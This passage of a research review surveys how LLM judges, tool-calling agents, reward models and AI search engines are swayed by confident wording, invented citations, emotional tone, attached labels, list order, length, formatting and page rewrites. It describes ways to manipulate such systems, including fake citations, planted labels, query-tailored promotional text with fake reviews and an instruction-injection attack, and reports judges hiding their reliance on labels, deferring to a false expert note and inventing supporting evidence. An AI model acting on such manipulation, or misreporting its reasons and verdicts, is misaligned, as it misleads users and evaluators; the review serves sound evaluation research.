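The hardest of EMBER's pairs for a judge should be those that set a hedged right answer against a confident wrong one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 500 pairs of this kind, using questions from TruthfulQA, a public collection about common misconceptions. They had Llama-3.3-70B make the wrong answers assertive and the right ones tentative. One wrong answer became "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously."

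In a second test, the wrong answers cited invented research. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer assertive, right answer hedged | Wrong answer cites invented research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Assertive wording therefore rarely led these judges to a wrong answer, at least on questions like these. Tripathi and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2024 models, where assertive rewrites flipped about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons. Their questions were more general, so the judges could rely less on well-known facts. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and newer models may have seen its questions and answers in training.

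The 99.0% also doesn't prove that Claude ignored the tone. Only wrong answers were assertive, so a judge that penalizes words such as "indisputable" would do well for the wrong reason, and EMBER's judges did mark down emphasis. The hedging may also have been weaker than intended, since Yin and colleagues' example of a hedged right answer begins "Nothing in particular happens" and contains no hedge.

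### When a wrong answer cites a source

Invented citations reduced accuracy far more. Gemma 4 was right 51.0% of the time, about the same as random guessing, compared with 92.8% in the other test.

Yin and colleagues don't report how accurate the judges were on unaltered answers, so we can't attribute every error to the citations. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain most of them, because both tests used questions from the same collection, and Claude made errors in 1.0% of the pairs with assertive wording but 21.2% of those with citations. This comparison can't replace a test on unaltered answers, though, because if the assertive wording made judges less likely to choose wrong answers, they would have made more errors on unaltered pairs.

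Yin and colleagues describe the right answers in the citation test as unembellished, but they explain in their appendix that they had these answers rewritten too. One of them ends "not totally sure though," so the judges may have made some of their errors by penalizing hedging. Hedging did little harm in the other test, however, so it probably isn't the main cause of the errors.

A citation can also change what an answer claims. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The answer labeled wrong was that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism in 1998. Wakefield did assert a link in the paper, although the journal later retracted the paper and he was found guilty of fraud. The answer labeled right rejected the link without mentioning the paper. A judge that picked the first answer may have done so because that answer addressed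 the question more directly.

### Why other judges punished citations

Lukassen and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they added a made-up book, web address or quotation to only one of two answers. Judges that write text usually became less likely to pick the answer with the citation, as did the probability-only judges described earlier. The table shows how often the text-writing judges picked the better answer.

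| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Median of five 2026 judges that write text | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Median of eight judges that return only probabilities | 66% | 81% | 41% |

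Only GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded citations, and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided them most strongly.

Several differences in design could explain why citations helped wrong answers in one study and hurt answers in the other. The most obvious is how the citation fits into the text. Yin and colleagues worked citations into the sentence as support for the claim. One wrong answer credits a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." with showing that overcharging kills phones. Lukassen and colleagues put theirs in parentheses at the end, and some were absurd, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela explains that the last step of a process is the bird leaving its nest. In the probability-only judges, quotations changed more verdicts than books or web addresses did, which fits the idea that implausible sources do the most harm.

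The type of question differed too. Citing a study is relevant to whether overcharging kills a phone, but it adds little to answers involving computer code or role play, which made up part of Lukassen and colleagues' questions. Their labels for which answer is better are also less reliable, as the 67% accuracy without citations suggests.

The instructions may also matter. Yin and colleagues told their judges to pick the correct answer without explaining their choice, whereas Lukassen and colleagues had their text-writing judges compare the answers on six criteria, such as accuracy and depth, and explain themselves before choosing. Explaining might help a judge notice a strange source, but it can't be the whole reason, because the probability-only judges wrote no explanation and still tended to avoid citations.

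The use of newer models doesn't fully explain the difference either. GPT-4o, from 2024, avoided the citations in Lukassen and colleagues' test, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, was often misled by those in Yin and colleagues'. The clearest test would be to write both kinds of citation for the same questions, add each kind to the right answer and then to the wrong one, and leave the other answer unchanged.

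Until someone does this, neither result supports a general rule that AI judges trust or distrust citations. A made-up source may well help a wrong answer if it reads as part of the argument, but will probably hurt it if it looks added afterward.

A judge that avoids answers with invented citations isn't necessarily biased. A made-up source is a real defect, and adding one to the better answer may mean it is no longer better. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether judges also avoid answers with honest references, which would be a clear error.

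### Emotional tone

Emotional rewrites had an even larger effect. Lukassen and colleagues used CALM's math and science questions, where both answers are correct but one is clearer. Without a change in tone, the median text-writing judge from 2026 picked the clearer answer 97% of the time. That fell to 30% when the clearer answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. For the probability-only judges, it fell from 99% to 42%. Adding emotion to the less clear answer changed almost nothing, because the judges already rarely picked it.

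This penalty has little to do with confidence. An angry answer that opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" sounds very confident and a fearful one doesn't, but the judges penalized both. At the median, the 2026 text-writing judges changed 80% of their verdicts when the better answer was given an angry tone, 76% when the tone was fearful, 75% when it was sad and 44% when it was cheerful.

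Not all of these changes should count as errors. The judges had to choose the more helpful answer, and a correct solution that insults the user may be less helpful than a slightly clumsy one. The rewrites may also have made the explanations less clear.

Most of the cues in the study, including order, length and claims about what other people prefer, mainly changed the probability-only judges' verdicts when the judge was unsure. With these cues, 30% of verdicts changed when the judge had given its choice a probability below 0.6, and only 3% when it had given more than 0.9. An emotional tone or a citation on the better answer also reversed confident verdicts, so a judge's own probability is a poor guide to whether these two cues will change its verdict.

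### When both texts say the same thing

The studies so far leave open how much an assertive tone helps when two answers are equally good. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had one model write two summaries of the same document with the same meaning, made one more assertive, and asked five small open models which was better. Unlike in most of the studies so far, the judges could declare a tie.

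They compared three ways of asking:

- With the baseline prompt, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation.
- With structured chain-of-thought, the judge first considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- With Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on the same four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It can't change the notes afterwards, and must use only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 and rank the two.

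The assertive tone raised the share of verdicts for the rewritten summary by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt, by 8 to 14 with the four criteria, and by at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. The largest of these effects is well below the 31 to 39 points that a superlative added in Wang's tool experiments, where short listings gave the model far less to compare than a long summary does.

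Asking for structured reasoning therefore made the judges more susceptible to tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that this is because assertive text scores higher on criteria such as fluency. Another possible explanation is that judges given the four criteria had more ties to break. Before the rewrite, they called 71% to 84% of the pairs ties, so the assertive tone could give them a reason to choose. Judges with the baseline prompt almost never declared a tie, so they were already picking a side for other reasons.

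Ties may also make Proof-Before-Preference look better than it is. Judges using it called 82% to 94% of the original pairs ties, which is the right verdict for summaries with the same content. But a judge that calls nearly everything a tie would also avoid favoring assertive wording, and the confidence test didn't include pairs in which one summary was better. The study reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between the five models could be due to chance.

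The researchers also measured how often the judges' explanations matched the added cue, for example by praising an assertive summary for its precision. This happened in 48% to 67% of explanations with the baseline prompt and in 18% to 26% with Proof-Before-Preference. They got these figures by automatically comparing word meanings, so the figures are better for comparing prompts than for counting biased explanations.

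### Labels that someone else attaches

In all of these tests, the confident wording was part of the text being judged. A judge can also receive a claim about an answer from someone else, such as the person running the evaluation. An answer's writer wants it to win, while the evaluator usually has no stake in the result, so it can be sensible to trust an evaluator's label and ignore the same words in an answer.

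Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested labels of this kind. Their prompt showed two answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and then added a sentence about each. One such sentence was "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." GPT-4o picked the first answer in 62% of 100 pairs when it had the expert label and the other answer's source was unknown, and in 44% when the labels were swapped. Counterbalancing gives the expert label's share:

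share = ½ × 62% + ½ × (100% − 44%) = 59%

The expert label therefore moved GPT-4o 9 points away from an even split. By the same calculation, an answer labeled as human won 53.5% against one of unknown origin, which is too close to 50% to mean much with 100 pairs. An answer labeled as from 2025 won 65% against one labeled as from 1950, a larger effect than that of the expert label. The researchers tried the expert label only with GPT-4o and only on these questions.

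These figures don't show how often the labels caused mistakes, because the study measured changes in verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right. The reliance on labels is harder to defend because the judges didn't disclose it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to explain every choice, and none of their explanations mentioned a label. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so someone who read only them couldn't tell that the labels had any influence.

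A dishonest answer might also imitate such a label. In this prompt, the labels were ordinary sentences directly after the second answer, and nothing marked them as the evaluator's words, so an answer that ended with a similar sentence about itself could look much the same to the judge. The researchers didn't test this.

### Judges that can check the evidence

A judge that only reads text can't look up a source or test a claim, but some newer judges that grade the work of AI agents can run code, query databases and open the files the agent changed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) tested whether such a judge still defers to an expert's claim when the evidence contradicts it.

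Four models judged whether agents had completed tasks such as moving files or fixing software, and automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. Each model first judged a task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note was false whenever the model's initial majority verdict was right.

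Every model changed some correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks. In the worst case, a model changed 40% of its correct verdicts on one set. In one database task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the records again, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work.

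This kind of deference was the most common failure in the two Claude judges. In three other judging runs, language models classified each harmful change by comparing the judge's work with and without the note. By their classifications, Sonnet 4.6 had reached the correct conclusion and then rejected it in 67% of cases, and Opus 4.7 in 75%. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence for the expert's view.

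Following the expert's notes sometimes helped. Sonnet 4.6 gave up 18% of its correct verdicts when a note contradicted them, but also 30% of its wrong ones. About a third of these corrections came from better investigation, and the judge hadn't properly justified the rest. If it started with 85 correct verdicts out of 100 (an invented figure), it would lose about 15 of them and correct about 5 of the other 15, leaving about 74 correct. This example overstates the harm that real reviewers would cause, because they wouldn't contradict the judge every time.

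Brown and colleagues also varied the note's wording, using Sonnet 4.6 and a list of possible errors. Calling the errors "definitely" present had the largest effect, followed by "likely" and "appears", and then "might". Among the sources the note was attributed to, a domain expert had the most effect and another AI judge had the least. A note that named a source without making a claim had about as little effect as filler text of the same length.

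Certainty markers made a reviewer's claim more persuasive, but they had made EMBER's judges less likely to favor an answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a plausible explanation is that "definitely" suggests an independent reviewer has checked, whereas the writer of an answer has every reason to sound sure.

The claim had the most influence when it appeared in the judge's instructions or in a final message from the user. When the researchers inserted it among the agent's own messages, where a boast by the agent would appear, the effect fell by roughly half. The claim therefore influenced Sonnet 4.6 less when it seemed to come from the agent under review, but it still had an effect.

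Even a note from someone outside who had "only skimmed" the work and thought the agent "might not" have finished changed about 10% of correct verdicts.

More investigation didn't reliably stop the judges from deferring to the expert. In runs with more steps, the Claude models changed more correct verdicts, while the open models changed fewer. Longer runs may involve harder tasks, so this doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more deferential. But giving the judges access to the evidence wasn't enough to keep them from deferring, since they often found the right answer and then reported the expert's instead.

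## How list order and text length combine with confident wording

Models react to an option's position in the list and to the length of its description. Adding praise makes the description longer. Unless an experiment controls for both length and position, either effect can look like a preference for confident wording or hide a real preference.

### Identical tools in a different order

Wang measured order bias by offering agents two tools with identical listings. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both called a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so the first tool received about 86% of the calls. This gap isn't directly comparable to the 43 or 44 points that stacked praise added, because an order gap can reach 100 points, while praise starts from about an even split and can add only about 50.

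Not every model prefers the option listed first. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, GPT-4o always chose the first tool, and DeepSeek-V3 and the other OpenAI models chose it in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 21%. Allouah and colleagues also found that the favored positions on a shopping page differed between models.

Claude's preference for the listing shown second may have hidden part of its response to sales language. Across all tasks in the main exploratory experiment, it chose the sales-heavy listing at a rate about 18 percentage points above an even split. In the two kinds of task where it had little order preference, the rate was 39 points above. Wang singled out these tasks after seeing the data, so the larger figure is only suggestive.

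The next table shows how often nano and mini chose a tool in each place when the rival's listing was plain.

| Model and listing | Tool comes first | Tool comes second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, plain | 76% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, superlative | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, stacked praise | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 86% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, superlative | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, stacked praise | 98% | 82% |

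Stacked praise raised the call rate of a tool in first place by 18 percentage points in nano and 12 in mini. For a tool in second place, it raised the rate by 69 points in nano and 74 in mini. A tool in first place is already called in most trials, so its rate has less room to rise. This explains only part of the difference, because praise also multiplied the odds that nano would call the tool by about 5 in first place and about 130 in second.

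Praise usually overcame order in both models. When a praised tool in second place competed with a plain tool in first, the praised tool won 98% of the calls in nano and 82% in mini. Wang compares these shares with the 76% and 86% that a plain tool won from first place in other trials. The two shares in mini are too close to separate, so Wang concludes that praise beats order only in nano. The near tie means that, in mini, a provider would do about as well with first place as with praise. A single claim of popularity or expert approval did not overcome order in mini, where a tool with one of these claims won only 42% or 47% of the calls from second place.

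When a tool covered the wrong region or language, both models chose the other tool regardless of order. When a praised tool's numeric limit was too small, Nano still chose it in 51% of trials on average, but in about 15% when it came first and 86% when it came second. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular list. Nano normally favors the first tool, so its usual order bias can't explain this difference.

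### What first place is worth to a shopping agent

GPT-4o always chose the first of two neutral tools, but with products, a small price difference outweighed its preference for the first option. When Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the first of two identical products, GPT-4o switched to the second at a premium of 1.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at 1.2%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.9%, Llama-3.3-70B at 3.2% and GPT-4o mini at 14.0%. Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B still hadn't switched at 80%, but these two models barely react to price.

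Order also changes how large a price increase a cue can offset. For GPT-4o, "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" offset a 7.1% higher price when the product was listed first, but no increase when it was listed second. The expert endorsement offset 25.7% in first place and 13.1% in second, while the claim of 100,000 customers offset 22.8% and 20.4%. The effect of the strongest claim therefore depended much less on order than the effects of the weaker ones. Jev, the model that returns only probabilities, was more sensitive to order. It accepted a premium of more than 26% for the claim of 100,000 customers in first place, but only 4.2% in second.

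### Why recent AI judges show less order bias

Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Every judge had instructions to ignore the order. The two judges from 2024 still changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond those that changed by chance, but the five text-writing judges from 2026 changed at most 6. All eight judges that return only probabilities had a clear order bias, of up to 24 verdicts per 100.

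Judges and tool-calling agents probably differ partly because they have different amounts of information to compare. An agent can distinguish identical listings only by their order, while the two answers a judge sees usually differ in many ways. When Wang's listings were equivalent but not identical, nano's order gap fell from 72 to 47 points, though mini's didn't fall. Similarly, GPT-4o chose the first product in about 65% of Buecheler and colleagues' trials with weak cues, compared with 56% across all their cues.

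But information can't explain the differences among the judges, because they all read the same answers. Model size can't fully explain them either. Perplexity and Cloudflare built two of the probability-only judges on Qwen3.8-27B, which had little order bias as a text-writing judge, yet both had a clear order bias. This may be partly because they don't write an explanation before choosing, but their training also differs from Qwen's.

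The task can reverse which list position a model prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second of two tools in Wang's trials but the first of two products in Buecheler and colleagues' trials.

Whether the model can declare a tie also matters. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave pairs of identical answers to five judge models from 2024 and 2025 and let them declare ties. The judges chose the first and second answers at rates that differed by at most 4 percentage points. Wang's agents, by contrast, had to call one of the tools. A judge that declares a tie between identical answers may still choose based on order when the answers differ slightly.

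Soumik's other results suggest that this happens. He showed Claude Sonnet 4 ordinary pairs of answers in both orders and counted any disagreement between its two verdicts as a tie. Ties made up 33% of the pairs, but only 13% when the prompt asked for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning. Some of these pairs may have been real ties, and some verdicts may have changed by chance, so the figures don't measure only order bias.

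Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of either position, but accuracy depends on how the two verdicts are combined. Counting disagreements as ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% on a set of pairs where one answer was clearly better. Lukassen and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from the two orders, which changed the accuracy of the probability-only judges by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Both methods double the number of requests.

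None of these studies gave the 2026 judges two identical tools to choose between. That test would show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the task.

### When extra words help and when they hurt

GPT-4o's preference for headphones with a printed serial number showed that even an irrelevant sentence can decide a tie. An experimenter who added praise to only one of two equally priced products might therefore credit the praise with an effect that any sentence would have had.

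When Buecheler and colleagues gave the rival product a filler sentence of similar length, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth 10.6% of the price of headphones, compared with 12.9% without the filler. For coffee machines, the figures were 11.2% and 15.0%. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, so the drop may be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, most of the claim's value remains. When both products had a neutral sentence, the difference between the two sentences was worth only 0.9%.

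Length can't explain the main effect of praise in Wang's trials either, because filler kept the listings equally long. But plain listings need more filler than praised ones to reach the same length. If a model tends to avoid listings with more filler, as Jev did in the product study, praise would look more effective than it is.

For AI judges, extra words can help or hurt an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added redundant phrases to the better of two correct answers to math and science questions. All five text-writing judges from 2026 penalized the padding often enough to count as biased, as did three of the eight probability-only judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored it. The judges had instructions to ignore length, but padding also makes an answer less clear, and the better answer's main advantage was its clarity.

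Soumik tested longer answers that elaborated on the original without adding new facts. The table shows the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

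When Soumik made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it off, all five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of pairs. So even the judges that didn't favor elaboration could detect when the extra text was useful.

The same split appears in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to give high-scoring answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math questions. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, using both a correct answer of about 170 words and a wordier version of about 480. The incorrect answers averaged about 180 words. A model that scored answers only on correctness would do equally well with both versions.

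An older reward model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was wordy, so they could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

Across a broad collection of answers, however, the scores of one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still rose with length (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model). Longer answers in such a collection may be better, so this correlation doesn't show how the model treats extra words in an otherwise unchanged answer.

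If a confident rewrite adds words, a test may overestimate the effect of confidence on a judge that favors longer text, such as Llama 3.3-70B, and may miss a real preference for confidence in a judge that penalizes padding.

### Formatting can also pass for confidence

A model asked to make an answer sound authoritative may add headings, bullet points and bold type. Soumik gave judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which produces this kind of formatting. Averaged over both orders of presentation, the judges chose markdown more often than prose, by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 10 for GPT-4o.

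Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. The sample is too small to estimate the human preference precisely, but readability alone is unlikely to explain a preference as strong as 97%.

Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference from 68 to 49 points in Claude and from 76 to 60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Formatting doesn't affect the main tool and product results, because Wang and Buecheler and colleagues added only plain sentences, but it could matter in studies where a model rewrote whole answers.

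### The effect that remains

Wang's held-out tasks give the clearest evidence that the effect of praise doesn't depend on order bias. With plain listings, nano had almost no order preference, choosing a tool in 55% of trials when the tool was listed first and 50% when it was listed second. Stacked praise raised these shares to 75% and 100%. The listings were also equal in length, so neither order nor length can account for the increase.

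Length doesn't explain the penalty for hedging in EMBER either, because certainty markers also add words but made GPT-4o reject far fewer correct answers than hedges did.

Length is harder to rule out in Wang's conflict trials, where the praised listing was also longer, but comparing different kinds of praise helps. When the unsuitable tool had a numeric limit, a claim of popularity raised wrong picks by 2 points in nano and 5 in mini, while a superlative raised them by 23 and 20. The popularity claim can be the longer of the two, as in the weather example, so the superlative's larger effect must come mostly from its content. The four kinds of praise together added much more text, and length may have contributed to their effect.

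## Web pages that promote their own publisher in AI search

In the experiments so far, the confident option was already in the model's prompt, but a web page has to be retrieved and selected before the model can read it. When someone asks ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google for the best project management software, the system may or may not search the web. If it does, a search engine retrieves some pages, the system ranks them, and the top few go into the language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer, cites some of the pages and recommends some products. A page that praises its publisher can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

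In a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, if there is a search) × P(cited, if retrieved)

In an invented example, suppose a system searches the web for 50% of requests, retrieves a certain page in 20% of those searches and cites it in half of the resulting answers. The chance of a citation is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. The publisher then rewrites the page to sound more authoritative. When the system retrieves the page, it now cites it 60% of the time, but it retrieves the page in only 15% of searches, because the new wording matches fewer of them. The chance of a citation drops to 4.5%. Even when the system cites the page, it may not recommend the publisher.

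Martinez describes such losses in SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test that included the retrieval step and searched 171,003 documents. Rewriting the main text of pages for AI search reduced their presence in the top 20 results by about 9%, their presence in the final top ten by 16% and their citations by 6%. If these are relative falls, and the model could cite only pages in the top ten, the rewritten pages that got that far received about 12% more citations than before (0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 1.12), which wasn't enough to make up for the pages that dropped out. Most experiments on rewritten pages can't detect these dropouts because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes, they keep the set of retrieved pages fixed.

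### Rewriting a page to sound authoritative

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023) for editing pages so that AI search uses them more. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, chosen at random, and measured the share of the new answer that cited that page, giving more weight to sentences near the start. The five pages' shares add up to 100%.

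They also had GPT-3.5 grade each citation on seven qualities, such as relevance and influence, and rescaled the grades to make them comparable with the shares. The table shows both measures for some of the nine kinds of rewrite.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Impression graded by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 19.3 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% | 22.9 |
| Added citations | 24.6% | 21.9 |
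| Added statistics | 25.2% | 23.7 |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | 24.7 |

Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant improvement from a persuasive, authoritative tone, though they had expected one. Quotations raised a page's share of the answer by a relative 41%, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that these methods raise visibility by "up to 40%". That figure measures a page's share of one answer once the page is in the prompt, not how many visitors it gets.

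The authoritative tone scored higher than added citations on the graded impression. This is weak evidence that the tone helped, because GPT-3.5 both wrote and graded the answers, and any bias toward authoritative prose could affect both steps.

The successful rewrites also don't show that GPT-3.5 favored facts, because it may have favored text that only looked like evidence. Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on whether the added statistics and references were true. One rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots without giving a source.

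Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied how a model answers a question when two web pages contradict each other. They collected web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and asked it the question. They then used Claude to edit the "yes" paragraphs, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

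Making a paragraph sound extremely confident had a neutral or negative effect, as did the other changes of style, which included adding scientific references. Making a paragraph more relevant to the question helped, even when the only change was an opening line saying that the text was about that question.

The confident rewrite may also have made the paragraphs slightly less relevant. The longest phrase that a paragraph shared with the question averaged 2.17 words after this rewrite, compared with 2.41 when the researchers only added an author's contact details and 6.89 when they added the opening line. Because these models responded so strongly to relevance, a slight loss of it could have hidden a small benefit from confidence.

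Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the rewrites of Aggarwal and colleagues with two models from 2024, on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Some queries asked for a product, and others asked a factual or debatable question. For products, the model read about ten descriptions and recommended the best five. The score is the number of places a page rose in the model's citation order after the rewrite, so a negative score means the page fell.

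| Change | GPT-4o mini, retail products | Claude 3.5 Haiku, retail products | GPT-4o mini, web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Added statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 | −0.53 |
| Simpler language | +0.03 | −0.43 | +0.02 |
| Summary added at the top | +0.36 | −0.32 | +0.10 |
| Page moved to first place in the prompt | +2.77 | +1.61 | +0.87 |

The authoritative tone made almost no difference with GPT-4o mini. It raised retail products by an average of 0.11 places, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of results over 500 queries, the true average gain is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a place.

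When Claude ranked retail products, those with descriptions rewritten to sound authoritative fell by half a place. The tone probably wasn't the cause, because every type of rewrite lowered the products' ranking, and simpler language lowered it by almost as much. The rewrites may have shared a flaw, such as lost detail.

With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and topic gave a significant gain, and none involved the authoritative tone. The gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same method. Moving a page to first place in the prompt helped far more than any rewrite.

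Statistics helped in the first study but hurt in this one. Puerto and colleagues attribute such differences to what each study measured, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without the model citing it earlier.

An authoritative tone probably did less for web pages than superlatives did for tools because the competing tools were almost identical, while web pages differ in what they cover and how well they answer the question. After reviewing the field, Martinez rates the evidence that an authoritative tone helps as "weak and unstable", and the evidence for relevance and position in the prompt as strong.

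### Text written to win one particular search

General rewrites may fail because they ignore the query and the competitors. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CORE, which uses both, in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 lists of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote the last product in each list. A language model drafted reasons for ranking that product higher, and the researchers added them to the product's description. They checked the new ranking and had the model revise the reasons until the ranking was close enough to their target or they ran out of attempts.

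Without added text, the models largely kept the order of the search results, so the product listed last never reached the top five. With the best kind of text for each model, it reached first place in 80.3% of trials and the top five in 91.4%. The added text either laid out reasoning about the products or imitated customer reviews, with phrases such as "After buying this item, I compared it to alternatives and found". The reasoning worked better on GPT-4o and Claude, and the reviews worked better on Gemini and Grok.

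Order therefore doesn't always outweigh wording. But a real publisher usually doesn't know which query a shopper will type or which nine rivals will appear beside its product, and can't keep revising the text until that exact search favors its product. Martinez adds that the method can generate fake reviews, and that because the product's starting place is fixed, the experiment tests reranking, not whether a search would find the product. The researchers similarly warn in their University of Illinois guide, *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, that retrieval doesn't guarantee a recommendation.

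The experiment can't show how much confidence contributed, because the added text also made the description longer, compared the product with its rivals and sometimes claimed personal experience. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the added text with neutral text that made the same points.

Martinez also reports a 2025 attack that raised a commercial system's recommendation rate for a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The attackers used text designed to instruct the model, so the attack doesn't isolate the effect of praise.

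### Companies that rank themselves first

Many companies simply publish articles that rank the best products in their field and put their own product first. According to The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (June 2026), Shopify, which sells software for online stores, has published at least 60 such lists, and the project management company ClickUp has published nearly 300. When the reporter asked ChatGPT for the best way to set up an online storefront, it named Shopify first and cited Shopify's own rankings. ChatGPT might have named Shopify anyway, because the company is well known. The design company Figma, which has published at least six such lists, told the reporter that its lists help people understand what it does and how it compares with other tools.

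Most of the data on these lists comes from the search marketing industry, which sells tools and advice for getting into AI answers. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the search marketing software company Ahrefs, analyzed ChatGPT's answers to 750 prompts. The prompts asked for the best software, consumer products or agencies, such as web designers. Articles listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the pages that ChatGPT used as sources. Most of these articles came from third parties, but in 34% of the software answers, ChatGPT recommended a company and cited that company's own list. The figure was 17.2% for agencies and 4% for consumer products, whose makers rarely publish lists that include competitors.

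Ordinary pages describing a company's services appeared in 37.2% of software answers, slightly more often than its lists. Allsopp also checked 250 Google results pages for searches such as "best CRM software" and found a list that ranked its own publisher first on 67.6% of them. These lists are so common in search results that ChatGPT would cite some of them even if it didn't favor self-praise.

Allsopp counted a company's own pages only when ChatGPT recommended that company, so the 34% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT cited a company's list and then recommended only its competitors. Still, Allsopp concluded from the data that agencies and software companies should publish such lists.

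In *Self-promotional listicles analysis*, Wells (2026) analyzed 232,000 citations of software lists on six services from December 2025 to February 2026. Wells works at Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking AI search. About 11% of the citations went to lists in which the publisher promoted its own product. The share was 10.4% for Perplexity and 10.3% for Google's AI Mode, but only 3.6% for ChatGPT.

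The sample contained only lists, and only the 1,000 that each service retrieved most often each week. Wells describes the 11% as a share of all citations in AI search, but the share among all the pages these services cite is probably lower because of how the sample was chosen. The method checked whether a list promoted its publisher's product, but not whether it ranked that product first.

Wells's 3.6% for ChatGPT is compatible with Allsopp's 34%, because an answer can cite many lists. Allsopp's 750 prompts led to 26,283 source links, or about 35 per prompt, of which about 15 would be lists. If each list had an independent 3.6% chance of promoting its publisher, the chance that an answer cited at least one such list would be:

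1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁵ ≈ 42%

The two studies used different prompts and dates, so this is only a rough check.

### Cited but not recommended

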